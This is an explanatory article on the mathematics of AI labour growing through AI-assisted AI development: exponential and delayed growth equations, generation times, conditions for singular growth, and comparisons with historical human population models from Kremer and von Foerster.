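# Exponential growth of AI labour when AI systems help build more AI

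## The equation, what it counts and what it assumes

The exponential model describes how AI labour, the amount of work AI systems can do, would grow if AI systems did the work of producing more AI. AI labour is counted in human-worker equivalents, the number of people who would get the same work done in the same time. In the model, each unit of AI labour adds to the total at a constant rate, so the total grows by the same percentage every year, as savings do under compound interest. Economists and AI researchers use the model, and more elaborate versions of it, to reason about how fast AI could develop once it takes over part or all of its own development.

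The statistician Irving John Good described the underlying loop in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a gifted baby. People would educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and then ask it to "design a far more economical and larger machine". Good expected science to develop explosively after that, and guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

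The version that later writers quote comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of even the cleverest person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) starts from this passage and spells out a step that Good left implicit, that the process can repeat. Each system builds a successor that is better at building than it is.

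Good describes a loop but not how fast it runs. His argument also assumes more than the exponential model does, because it starts with a machine cleverer than any human. The model assumes only that AI systems do useful work in producing more AI, and that the amount of this work is proportional to the number of systems. Ord likewise uses "recursive self-improvement", the common name for the loop, for everything from cases in which humans still do almost all the work to cases in which AI does all of it.

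### The equation and its solution

Let A be the stock of AI labour and t the time in years. If each unit of AI labour adds r new units a year, then A units add rA units a year:

dA/dt = rA

The left-hand side is the speed at which the stock is growing at a given moment. Doubling the stock exactly doubles this speed. If the speed rose with some other power of A, growth would be slower or faster than exponential. The same equation is a simple model of an animal population, where the constant is the birth rate minus the death rate. For AI labour, the constant r, which Ord writes as k, is also a net figure, equal to what AI systems add minus what drops out of use.

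Solving it takes three steps. Divide both sides by A, which gives (1/A)(dA/dt) = r. The left-hand side is now the rate of change of ln A, the natural logarithm of A, so ln A rises in a straight line:

ln A(t) = ln A₀ + rt

where A₀ is the stock at the start. Raising e to the power of each side then gives

A(t) = A₀e^(rt)

The stock has doubled when e^(rt) = 2, which gives t = ln 2 / r, or about 0.69 / r. This time doesn't depend on A₀ or the date, so growing from 1,000 units to 2,000 takes as long as growing from one million to two million.

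Suppose the stock begins at 1,000 human-worker equivalents and r is 0.7 a year, so each unit adds new units at a rate of 0.7 a year. The doubling time is 0.69 / 0.7, or about a year. The stock grows to roughly 2,000 after one year, 4,100 after two, 8,200 after three, 16,400 after four and 33,100 after five. It grows by 101 per cent each year rather than 70, because units added early in the year help make more units later that year.

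In the model, "exponential" describes the shape of the curve, though in everyday speech it often just means fast. The pace depends entirely on r, so exponential growth can be slow. With r = 0.02, the same equation gives a doubling every 35 years.

Nor does the equation have to hold for ever to be useful. As Ord notes, exponential growth is often a good description of the start of a compounding process that later levels off. The standard way to write this subtracts a term that is tiny at first:

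dA/dt = rA − rA²/K

Here K is a ceiling on the stock. The growth rate is still 99 per cent of its original value when A is a hundredth of K, and falls to half when A is half of K. If the ceiling is several orders of magnitude above the starting point, the simple exponential will closely fit the stock's growth through most of those orders of magnitude, but not near the ceiling.

### What A can count

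A could stand for the number of copies of AI systems, how capable those systems are, or the work they do. The choice affects whether "exponential" has a definite meaning.

Copies are the easiest unit to picture but the least stable. A copy of a newer model may do several times the work of a copy of an older one, and the same model does more in a day on faster hardware. It is also not always clear where one system stops and another begins. Good remarked in his 1962 essay that if machines communicated closely enough, it would be a matter of definition whether there was one machine or several. Merging ten cooperating systems into one would cut the count by 90 per cent without changing the work done.

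Capability is closer to what Good had in mind, but it is harder to measure because there is no agreed definition of intelligence. Ord cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns a wide variety of skills, rather than the skills it already has. Even if people agreed on a definition, they would still have to decide how much weight to give each kind of skill.

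Another, less familiar difficulty is that the equation makes sense only if "twice as much A" has a meaning. Even if everyone agreed on a ranking of all AI systems from least to most intelligent, the ranking would show that one system is ahead of another, but not by how much.

Chess ratings show how the same progress can look linear or exponential depending on the measure. In the statistical model behind them, each player has a strength, and the odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. The Elo rating is the logarithm of that strength, usually scaled so that 400 points correspond to a factor of ten in the odds. If a chess program gains 50 points a year, its rating grows linearly, but its odds against an opponent of fixed strength grow exponentially, by a third every year. Ord observes that papers reporting linear progress in computer chess could equally well have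 reported exponential progress from the same games.

The same holds for any quantity. If B is the natural logarithm of A, then dA/dt = rA and dB/dt = r describe the same events. A plot of intelligence scores therefore can't confirm or refute exponential growth, whether it shows an exponential curve or a straight line, unless there is a reason to prefer the scale used.

Some growth equations, though not this one, have solutions that reach infinity at a finite date, which Ord calls singular growth. Replacing A with its logarithm neither creates nor removes this effect, because if a quantity becomes infinite by a certain date, so does its logarithm. Switching between a scale with a ceiling and one without can do either. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, a common engineering measure of how long a system runs before it makes a mistake. It becomes infinite when the system's success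 rate reaches 100 per cent, and there is nothing paradoxical about a perfect success rate. He regards METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, as somewhat similar. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kind of tasks tested, but the system might still lack other abilities.

Measuring AI labour in human-worker equivalents avoids most of this trouble. The unit has a true zero, and amounts of it can be added. Two data centres that can each do the work of 500 engineers can together do the work of 1,000. The unit also fits the process the equation describes, because work produces new AI systems. With this unit, the statement that AI labour grows at a rate proportional to its amount becomes an empirical claim that could be false. If twice as much AI labour adds less than twice as much new AI labour, the equation is wrong, and relabelling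 the axis does not change that.

A figure in worker equivalents holds only for a stated range of tasks, since an AI system might write software as fast as fifty programmers and be unable to do any of an electrician's job. In this model, the relevant tasks are those that go into making AI. The conversion also fails for a problem that one exceptional system can solve but no number of ordinary workers could. Ord makes a related point about recent models that track the efficiency of AI rather than its intelligence. He says they describe something better called a "labour explosion" than an intelligence explosion. He treats such models as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also spend effort on making themselves more intelligent.

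### Compute and software efficiency

Good's request for a "more economical and larger machine" named two separate ways to get more AI labour. A larger machine has more compute (C), the hardware available to run AI systems. A more economical machine has higher software efficiency (S), the AI labour obtained from each unit of compute. The stock is the product of the two:

A = C × S

Ord uses the same relation with different letters. He finds the idea of feeding AI labour back into its own efficiency as early as 1985, in the work of the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff.

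If an operator has 10,000 chips and each chip does a tenth of one person's work, the stock is 1,000 human-worker equivalents. Doubling the chips or doubling the work per chip gives 2,000, and doubling both gives 4,000. Because the two factors multiply, their growth rates add. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, ln A = ln C + ln S, and the rate of change of each logarithm is the proportional growth rate of the quantity inside it. Hence

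growth rate of A = growth rate of C + growth rate of S

If compute grows at 0.4 a year and software efficiency at 0.3, AI labour grows at 0.7, the rate in the earlier example. Doubling times can't be added in the same way. At these rates, compute doubles every 1.7 years, efficiency every 2.3 years, and AI labour about every year.

The formula is an accounting identity, so it holds whatever drives C and S. Investors might pay for more chips with profits from an unrelated business, and human researchers might find all the software improvements. A would still grow exponentially if C and S did, even though no AI labour helped produce AI. The equation dA/dt = rA is a stronger claim, that the growth comes from A itself.

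### When humans also build AI

In the simplest version of the model, AI systems do all the building. Ord points out that treating total labour as compute times efficiency carries the same restriction, and that a mixture of human and AI labour is possible to model at the cost of some complication. The easiest way to add people is a constant flow. If humans add h units of AI labour a year, then

dA/dt = h + rA

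A substitution solves this. Let B = A + h/r. Since h and r are constants, B changes exactly as fast as A does, and h + rA is the same thing as rB. So dB/dt = rB, which is the original equation, and B grows as B₀e^(rt). Putting A back gives

A(t) = (A₀ + h/r)e^(rt) − h/r

AI's own contribution, rA, overtakes the human contribution, h, when the stock A reaches h/r. Suppose humans add 100 units a year, r is 0.5, and the stock starts at 10. The crossover then comes at A = 200. The stock after t years is 210e^(0.5t) − 200, which reaches 200 after about 1.3 years.

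| Years | AI labour (A) | Added per year by humans | Added per year by AI | Growth rate of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 5 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 146 | 100 | 73 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 371 | 100 | 185 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 741 | 100 | 371 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 2,358 | 100 | 1,179 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 30,967 | 100 | 15,483 | 0.50 |

AI supplies under 5 per cent of the additions at the start and 92 per cent after five years, although only the quantity of AI systems has changed. The human contribution still matters long after its share has become small. In the solution, h/r is added to A₀, so the steady human effort has the same long-run effect as 200 extra units at the start. Without that effort, the stock would need about six years to grow from 10 to 210.

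The last column shows the proportional growth rate falling from 10.5 to a little over 0.5 as AI takes over the work, contrary to a common expectation. It falls because a fixed 100 units a year is an enormous percentage of the stock at first but becomes negligible as the stock grows. Estimating r from the first year or two of such a process would give a value that is far too high.

That result assumes that people add a fixed number of units each year, as when construction crews install hardware at a steady pace. This assumption suits software research less well, because a better algorithm raises the output of every chip that runs it. Human researchers may therefore add a percentage of the existing stock each year. If that percentage is g, the equation becomes dA/dt = gA + rA, and the stock grows exponentially at the rate g + r from the first day, even if r is zero. Ord sketches a similar case,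 in which an explosion begins with exponential growth from human research alone and speeds up as AI takes over. The growth rate rises in his sketch, whereas it falls in the table. Measured exponential growth in AI labour is therefore compatible with either a strong feedback loop or none. Telling the two apart requires finding out how much of the growth would stop if AI systems stopped contributing.

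### The assumptions

The plain equation, with a single constant r, rests on six assumptions.

- Units of AI labour are additive, so that 2,000 worker equivalents do exactly twice the building work of 1,000, with nothing lost to duplicated effort or coordination.
- A constant share of AI labour goes into making more AI labour, and the rest goes to other customers and other tasks.
- Each unit that works on AI produces the same amount of new AI labour per year throughout, whether the stock is small or large and however many easy improvements people and machines have already found.
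- The other inputs, among them chips, electricity, data and money, grow in step with AI labour, so that none of them lags behind and holds it back.
- New AI labour starts to contribute at once, although a real loop takes some time to go round (its generation time).
- Losses are proportional to the stock, which means that wear, breakdown and retirement remove the same percentage of AI labour every year.

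## What sets the growth rate

The plain equation takes the growth rate, r, as given. Population biologists derive a species' growth rate from how many offspring each member has, how soon it has them and how likely it is to die before then. The same method works for AI labour, and it shows that the time AI takes to produce more AI can matter more than the amount it produces.

### Successors and generation time

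The generation time, T, is the time from when a unit of AI labour starts work to when the AI it helped to build starts work. Let m be the number of units at work at the end of a generation for each unit at the start. The stock grows only if m is above 1. If each unit adds 0.8 new units during a generation and 30 per cent of the old units go out of use, then m = 1 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 1.5.

After n cycles the stock is A₀mⁿ. A period of t years contains t/T cycles, so

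A(t) = A₀m^(t/T)

Because m equals e^(ln m), this is the familiar A₀e^(rt), with

r = ln(m) / T

Suppose one AI industry turns each unit of AI labour into two over a year. Its growth rate is ln 2, or 0.69 per year. A rival turns each unit into only 1.5, but does so every three months. The rival's growth rate is ln 1.5 / 0.25, or 1.62 per year, and its stock grows about fivefold in a year (1.5⁴).

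Halving T doubles r. To double r by raising m, the industry would have to square m, going from 2 to 4 or from 10 to 100. This is easy when m is close to 1, since a rise from 1.1 to 1.21 is enough. When m is already large, shortening the cycle is usually more promising. If losses push m below 1, a shorter cycle makes the stock shrink faster.

The formula is standard in epidemiology, where m is the number of people one infected person infects. *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics*, a study of two viruses in the Netherlands, gives it as R₀ = e^(rT), assuming that every infection takes the same time to lead to the next. In AI development the delay varies, since a single system might help improve another within days and contribute to a new chip years later.

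The Euler–Lotka equation, from the study of human and animal populations, covers the general case. Each successor that a unit leaves over its lifetime is discounted according to how late it arrives, as an investor discounts future income. The growth rate r is the discount rate at which the discounted total is exactly one. The calculation needs the whole spread of generation times, not just the average, as *Modelling preventive measures and their effect on generation times in emerging epidemics* sets out. If each unit leaves two successors after exactly a year, r is 0.69 per year. If one successor arrives after six months and the other after eighteen, the average is still a year, but r rises to 0.76 because the early successor starts leaving its own successors sooner.

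Inferring the causes of growth from its rate is therefore risky. *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers* (Wallinga and Lipsitch, 2006) describes this problem for new epidemics, where researchers observe the growth rate and have to infer the reproductive number. The inference is ambiguous because researchers can use several equations to make it. For AI labour, a measured growth rate of 0.7 a year could come from m = 1.06 every month, m = 2 every year or m = 33 every five years.

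### Delay in the equation

Calculus leads to the same point without separate generations. The plain equation assumes that new AI labour starts to contribute at once. If it takes T years to start, the additions today depend on the stock as it was T years ago:

dA/dt = bA(t − T)

Here b is the number of new units that each contributing unit adds per year. To solve the equation, try A(t) = A₀e^(rt). The left-hand side becomes rA₀e^(rt) and the right-hand side bA₀e^(rt)e^(−rT). Cancelling the common factor leaves

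r = b·e^(−rT)

Growth is still exponential, but r now appears on both sides, so the equation needs a numerical solution. The factor e^(−rT) is the share of the stock that is old enough to contribute. When the stock grows faster, a larger share of it is too new to contribute, which holds growth back.

| New units per contributing unit per year (b) | r with no delay | r with a delay of 3 months | r with a delay of 1 year |
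|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.83 | 1.75 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.44 | 3.39 |

With a one-year delay, making AI systems ten times as productive raises the growth rate r only from 0.57 to 1.75, because at the higher rate just 17 per cent of the stock is old enough to contribute. The stock then grows almost sixfold in a year, compared with 22,000-fold if there were no delay.

The mathematician Mikhail Burtsev arrives at a similar limit from a more detailed model. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks what becomes of a small extra gain in AI capability. The gain makes later research more productive, but it also leaves harder problems to solve. His reproduction number compares the two effects:

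R_AI = χa / σ

In this formula, a is the proportional boost to research productivity from each increment of capability, χ is the fraction of that boost that remains after testing, training and deployment into the next system, and σ is the rate at which further improvements get harder. An extra gain produces a larger one in the next round if R_AI is above 1, and fades away if R_AI is below 1.

Let λ be the rate at which such a gain grows and v the speed of research. Burtsev's equation, slightly rearranged, is

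λ/(vσ) + 1 = R_AI·e^(−λT)

As research gets faster, the first term shrinks towards zero, leaving λ = ln(R_AI)/T, which has the same form as r = ln(m)/T. With R_AI = 2 and a delay of half a year, making research ten times faster, from vσ = 1 to vσ = 10, raises λ from 0.53 to 1.17. Raising λ above 1.39 would require a shorter delay or a higher R_AI, however fast research becomes.

The similarity is only in form. Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, and λ describes how fast a lead grows over the path that progress would otherwise have followed, not how fast AI labour grows.

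The speed v doesn't appear in R_AI, so in Burtsev's basic model more money or more researchers can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying. Self-amplification can also end, because σ rises as research approaches the limit of current methods, until a new approach creates more room for improvement. Laboratories that learn enough from one another can amplify their gains as a group even if none of them would pass the threshold alone. Burtsev offers the half-year delay only as a plausible figure, and notes that researchers have no direct estimates of the quantities that make up R_AI. His work therefore can't be used to predict dates, though it supports the form of the limit.

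### How long the loops take

The generation time of AI labour depends on which feedback loop drives the growth. Ord's estimates, which are rough magnitudes rather than measurements, range from seconds to decades. An AI system can redesign its scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and memory, in seconds. Designing a better pretraining process, the long first stage of training a model, takes months. Designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits on current chips, takes decades, about as long as a human generation. Ord suggests that it might be a good idea to require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

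The shortest loop doesn't produce the fastest growth, although the formula implies that it should by a wide margin. A scaffold that improved by 0.1% every minute would double its output in under twelve hours. This doesn't happen, which suggests that m falls towards 1 after a few rounds. Ord thinks that a fixed model redesigning its own scaffold would make some improvements but is very unlikely to take off, because the scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research.

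Suppose the first redesign raises output by 10 per cent, the next by 5, the next by 2.5, and so on. Even if the series never ends, the total gain is only 21 per cent. The effect on long-run growth depends on whether these improvements carry over to new models. If engineers have to tune the scaffold afresh for each model, every generation gets the same 21 per cent and r doesn't change. If the improvements carry over and each new model allows another 21 per cent, the short loop raises the m of the longer one. In both cases, the pace of long-run growth depends on the training cycle.

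At the other end of the range, the gains may be large and lasting but come slowly. If a new chip-making technology took twenty years to develop and multiplied AI labour a hundredfold, r would be 4.6 / 20, or 0.23 a year, which is a doubling every three years.

This leaves training runs as the loop most likely to sustain rapid growth. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, examines how much retraining would slow a period of accelerating software progress after AI has fully automated AI research. By its estimates, the period lasts about three times as long with retraining as without it if the initial training run takes 100 days, and about twice as long if the run takes 30 days. Unless the inputs are very extreme, it lasts more than ten months in the 100-day case and more than seven months in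 the 30-day case.

A separate theoretical analysis in the note predicts a smaller slowdown. It assumes that training runs will have been getting shorter for some time and will already be very short when AI takes over the research. The gap between the two results comes from this assumption. Forethought calls the work a rough research note and has limited confidence in its methods.

### Cycles that get shorter

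So far T has been held constant. But AI labour may also shorten the cycle that produces it, and then r is not constant either.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, worked out an early version of this idea. In his estimate, the cost of computing halved about every four years thanks to the efforts of human computer scientists. Once artificial researchers matched them in number, he argued, "the halving time itself will halve", to two years. Let N be the size of the research community, human and artificial together, with the human community counted as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys and q the rate of spending on artificial researchers. In these letters, which differ from his, the model is

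dN/dt = qx

d(ln x)/dt = αN

The upper equation describes money buying researchers, more of them as computing gets cheaper. The lower one describes researchers making computing cheaper, at a rate proportional to their number. Solomonoff set α at (ln 2)/4, or 0.173, so that with N fixed at 1 computing power per dollar doubles every four years. Combining the two equations, with N = 1 and x = 1 at the start, gives

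dN/dt = α(N² − 1)/2 + q

The N² term makes the community grow faster than exponentially, and N reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive rate of spending. If a year's spending at the starting price would buy the equal of the whole human community, so that q = 1, Solomonoff puts that date 4.62 years away. With a tenth of the spending it is 11.11 years away, and with a hundredth 21.51. (Solving his equation exactly gives dates about a tenth of a year earlier.)

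The middle case was his own projection. He expected 10,000 machines with the computing power of a human brain to cost $100 million about forty years after he wrote, and assumed spending of $10 million a year from then on. He didn't expect an infinite result, noting that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down. He thought the critical assumption was that computing costs would keep falling exponentially. But he thought the research community could grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

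Ord presents a simpler version in which computers double in speed and AI researchers speed up with them. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then half a year, then a quarter, and so on. The total never exceeds four years, however many doublings it includes, so in this idealised model AI labour becomes infinite after four years.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec asked how much of this depends on the speed doubling each time. He first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor, but called this "too optimistic" because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete or dilute their effect. He then tried weaker assumptions. If speed rises with the square of accumulated knowledge, it still becomes infinite at a finite date. If speed is proportional to knowledge, it grows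 only exponentially.

Suppose each cycle adds one piece of knowledge and the first cycle takes two years. If speed rises with the square of knowledge, the nth cycle takes 2/n² years, and infinitely many cycles take about 3.3 years in total. If speed is proportional to knowledge, the nth cycle takes 2/n years, and the sum 2 + 1 + 2/3 + 1/2 + … has no upper limit. It takes ten years to complete 83 cycles and twenty to complete about 12,400. Knowledge then grows exponentially at a rate of 0.5 a year, even though each cycle is shorter than the one before.

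*SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) located the boundary more precisely and found that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. Ord restates the result in terms of cycles. For growth to reach infinity in finite time, the machines of generation n must be faster than the first ones by a factor that grows slightly more than in proportion to n. This threshold is so fine that nobody could tell from noisy data which side of it a real process was on.

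### A floor under the generation time

Solomonoff and Moravec both used continuous equations, in which each gain feeds back instantly. Ord objects that real AI systems improve in steps, and that this makes singular growth much harder to achieve.

Suppose a stock, A, starts at 1 and grows by A² per year. If it grows continuously (dA/dt = A²), it becomes infinite after one year. If the gain arrives only at the end of each yearly cycle, the stock is 2 after one year, 6 after two, 42 after three, 1,806 after four and about 3.3 million after five. This is far faster than exponential growth, but the stock is finite at every date. The doubling time shrinks towards zero while the generation time stays at one year, which is why Ord warns against using one as a stand-in for the other.

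He proves the general result as a theorem. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive cycles. Growth is singular if two conditions both hold, and only then:

- The cycle lengths add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many cycles fit into a finite time.
- The stock eventually passes every finite level if the cycles go on for ever.

If the cycle lengths don't add up to a finite total, only finitely many cycles finish by any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the stock is still finite on that date. If the stock has an upper limit, more cycles can't take it past that limit. If the cycle lengths do add up to a finite total and the stock has no upper limit, infinitely many cycles finish by a fixed date, and the stock passes every finite level before then.

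Growth is singular only if both conditions hold, no matter how easily one of them is met. If the nth cycle takes 1/n years, growth isn't singular even when every cycle multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 years, growth is singular even when that cycle adds only 1/n to A. The singularity can still be far off, since the cycle lengths in the second example add up to about 101 years.

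A delay in a continuous equation also prevents the stock from becoming infinite in finite time. If today's growth depends on the stock T years ago, then growth over the next T years depends only on past values of the stock, which are finite. The stock therefore stays finite for those T years, and the same argument applies to each later period of T years.

Any minimum generation time therefore rules out singular growth. If no cycle can take less than a day, at most 365 cycles fit into a year. In Ord's judgement, AI is very unlikely to bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero, because each kind of improvement seems to need some minimum time. Eth and Davidson (2025) raise the idea, in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, that AI systems could keep speeding up the training of their successors. Ord expects these gains to run out at some training time above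 zero.

This argument only requires that the loops that can keep delivering gains be slow. The scaffold loop takes seconds, but it doesn't threaten the conclusion if its gains soon run out. A system that kept learning as it worked and grew steadily better at research, with no separate training runs, could threaten it, because its floor might be too low to make much practical difference.

Once the cycle time T reaches its minimum, growth becomes linear if each cycle adds the same amount, and exponential at the rate ln(m)/T if each cycle multiplies the stock of AI labour by the same factor m. Ord finds the exponential case "quite plausible" and sketches four phases based on it.

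| Phase | Generation time | Growth of AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| Human-speed exponential | Set by human research | Constant rate |
| Acceleration | Falling as AI takes over | Rising rate |
| Machine-speed exponential | At its floor | Constant, much higher rate |
| Plateau | At its floor | Rate falls towards zero |

Growth in the third phase is exponential if cycle length has a floor and m stays constant, but nothing in the mathematics implies that m will stay constant. If successive improvements get harder to find, m falls towards 1 and growth slows, even though the cycles are as short as they can be. The plateau is also an assumption, although Ord notes that most people who study the subject share it. He lists several possible causes, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data.

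Suppose m is 1.5 throughout, the first cycle takes a year, and each later cycle is 10 per cent shorter than the one before. Without a floor on cycle length, all the cycles together take ten years, and the stock becomes infinite at the end of them. With a floor of one week, the cycles stop getting shorter after about 9.8 years. By then the growth rate has risen from 0.41 to about 21 a year, and the stock doubles every 12 days. The floor keeps the stock finite, but the growth is hardly more manageable. Ord makes a similar point about a far milder case, in which AI makes research ten times as fast and changes nothing else. Each year would then bring a decade's worth of progress at the human pace.

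In this example, the stock of AI labour has grown almost five-million-fold by the time the cycle reaches its minimum length. If AI labour could only reach a million times its starting level, growth would level off while the cycles were still getting shorter, and exponential growth at the minimum cycle length would never begin.

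## Why human labour did not multiply this way

People produce more people, so human populations follow the same equation as AI labour, dN/dt = rN, where N is the number of people. The growth rate r is again ln(m)/T, but here m is the number of daughters per woman who live to have children of their own, and T is the average age of mothers when those daughters are born.

Across a whole population, biology allows at most roughly eight surviving children per woman, about four of them daughters. If T is 28 years, the growth rate is then ln(4)/28 = 0.0495, or about 5 per cent a year, and the population doubles every 14 years.

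World population has never grown nearly that fast. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer compiled estimates going back a million years. The table shows his growth rates for four periods and what each implies if a generation always lasted 28 years.

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Surviving daughters per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC | under 0.00073% | over 95,000 years | 1.0002 |
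| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 0.037% | 1,900 years | 1.010 |
| AD 1 to 1600 | 0.073% | 950 years | 1.021 |
| 1960s | 2.0% | 34 years | 1.76 |
| Biological ceiling | 5.0% | 14 years | 4 |

Population growth peaked in the 1960s. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* puts it at about 2.3 per cent in 1963, the fastest year, which is less than half the ceiling.

Even the highest rate at which a human population could grow is low by industrial standards. An AI industry with a one-year generation time would match it by adding 5 per cent to its stock each year. For a human population to grow at 0.7 a year, the rate in this report's first worked example, each woman would need about 325 million surviving daughters if the generation time stayed the same, or four if women became mothers at the age of two.

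### Childhood, learning and money

Human labour multiplied slowly mainly because human generations are long. Pregnancy takes nine months, and a child then needs well over a decade to grow up. Larger families can't make up for this, because the growth rate, r, rises only with the logarithm of the number of surviving daughters per woman, m. Doubling m from four to eight would raise growth from 5.0 to 7.4 per cent a year.

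A population that grows quickly also consists largely of children. If nobody died, 59 per cent of a population growing at the ceiling rate would be under 18. Deaths would raise that share, since fewer people would reach older ages. The workforce would double every 14 years along with the rest of the population, but each worker would have more than one child to support.

People also have to learn their skills from scratch. Children don't inherit their parents' knowledge of engineering, so 1,000 engineers need 1,000 separate educations. If each takes 20 years, the total is 20,000 person-years of study. An AI model goes through its expensive training once, and the resulting skills are stored in its files, so every copy of the files has the same skills as soon as it runs.

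In *The Duplicator*, Holden Karnofsky distinguishes two ways of making more people. An ordinary clone shares its original's DNA but starts life as a baby and takes years to become an adult. The machine in his thought experiment, borrowed from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*, produces an adult with the original's memories and abilities. His later Cold Takes essay, *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, extends the idea to simulated people, who could be "instantly and accurately copied" like any software. Copying a model's files adds AI labour only if there is spare compute to run the copy. When new compute is added, it can run copies of a trained model without further training.

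The remaining obstacle is economic. A firm that doubles its profits can offer higher wages, build offices and buy equipment, but it can't use the money to create more people. Parents decide how many children to have, and they provide most of what Karnofsky describes as a massive investment of money, time and personal energy. Outside slavery, no investor owns a child's future earnings, so nobody can finance a larger generation of workers and collect the return. An AI operator can spend its profits on chips and run its existing model on them.

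### When more people meant more ideas

For most of history, though, production did influence population, because it determined how many people could eat. Kremer's model combines this with the idea that a larger population invents more.

Let Q be the level of technology. The amount of land is fixed, and output is QN^α, where α is below 1. Output per person is therefore QN^(α−1), which falls as more people share the same land. In Kremer's simplest version, population grows whenever income per person is above some level y* and shrinks whenever it is below, so it settles where income equals y*:

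N = (Q/y*)^(1/(1−α))

If α is two-thirds, population rises with the cube of technology, so doubling technology supports eight times as many people at the same standard of living. The economist Thomas Malthus made the underlying argument in 1798. Ashraf and Galor tested it in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (2011) by comparing countries whose land differed in productivity. They found that before industrialisation, better technology led to larger populations but not to significantly richer ones.

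Inventions complete the loop. The cost of discovering something doesn't depend on how many people go on to use it, so one person's improvement to the plough can raise every farmer's output. If each person is equally likely to invent something in a given year, whatever the size of the population, technology improves at a proportional rate βN, where β measures inventiveness per person. Population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. Putting the two together gives

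dN/dt = cN², where c = β/(1−α)

The growth rate of the population, cN, is now proportional to its size. Solving the equation gives

N(t) = N₀/(1 − cN₀t)

which becomes infinite when t reaches 1/(cN₀). This is singular growth, of the kind that Solomonoff and Moravec derived for machines.

Kremer compared population growth rates with population size over 37 periods, from a million years ago to 1990. In his basic estimate, each additional billion people was associated, on average, with 0.52 percentage points more growth per year. The fitted growth rate at zero population was close to zero, as the model predicts. The data ruled out the possibility that growth is unrelated to population, and three other sets of historical estimates gave the same qualitative result. If growth had followed the 0.52 estimate exactly from 1960, when the population was about 3 billion, the population would have become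 infinite in about 2023.

A better-known forecast gave a date only a few years later. In *Doomsday* (1960), the physicist Heinz von Foerster, with Mora and Amiot, fitted the same kind of curve to 24 population estimates covering 2,000 years and predicted that world population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, gives their equation as dN/dt = aN^(1+k), with a best-fitting k of about 1, which makes it essentially the same as Kremer's. On such a curve, each doubling takes half the time left before the forecast date. Population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960, and on the curve it would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025, according to Shendruk (2026) in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*.

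The exact day was probably a joke. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) that it was von Foerster's birthday and that the margin of error was five and a half years either way. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) argues that von Foerster never expected the event and thought that social, biological or ecological limits would intervene.

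### How good the evidence for the loop is

A curve fitted to world history can't show that population caused the inventions, because anything else that sped up over the same period would fit as well. Kremer therefore compared populations that had been isolated from one another. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have been technologically ahead when contact resumed around 1500.

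Larger regions had more advanced technology. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had cities and calendars. Australians were hunter-gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and stone tools with handles. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Population density was 4.85 people per square kilometre in the Old World, 0.36 in the Americas and 0.026 in Australia. Kremer calculated that the technology ranking of the four inhabited regions would match their size ranking by chance only once in 24 times, or once in 120 with Flinders Island included.

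Five regions are a small sample, and they differed in more than size. The model also fits the ranking of the regions much better than their actual densities. To match the Old World's density in 1500, Kremer's model needed growth to rise by 3.35 percentage points for each billion people, over six times his estimate from world history. Even then, it predicted a density of only 0.056 for the Americas, less than a sixth of the actual figure. He suggests several possible reasons, including differences in land quality and underestimates of the population in 10,000 BC.

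His population figures can also be used to check whether the coefficient stayed constant. If dN/dt = cN², then 1/N falls in a straight line at rate c. The figures give a coefficient of 2.4 percentage points of growth per billion people from 10,000 BC to AD 1, 0.25 from AD 1 to 1600, and 0.42 from 1600 to 1960, so it varied tenfold. The growth rate still rose with population from one long period to the next, well before industrialisation, which is the part of the finding that matters here. The evidence is much weaker for exact proportionality, and therefore for any particular date at which population would become infinite. Karnofsky also notes an open debate about whether past growth followed an accelerating curve.

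### How the loop broke

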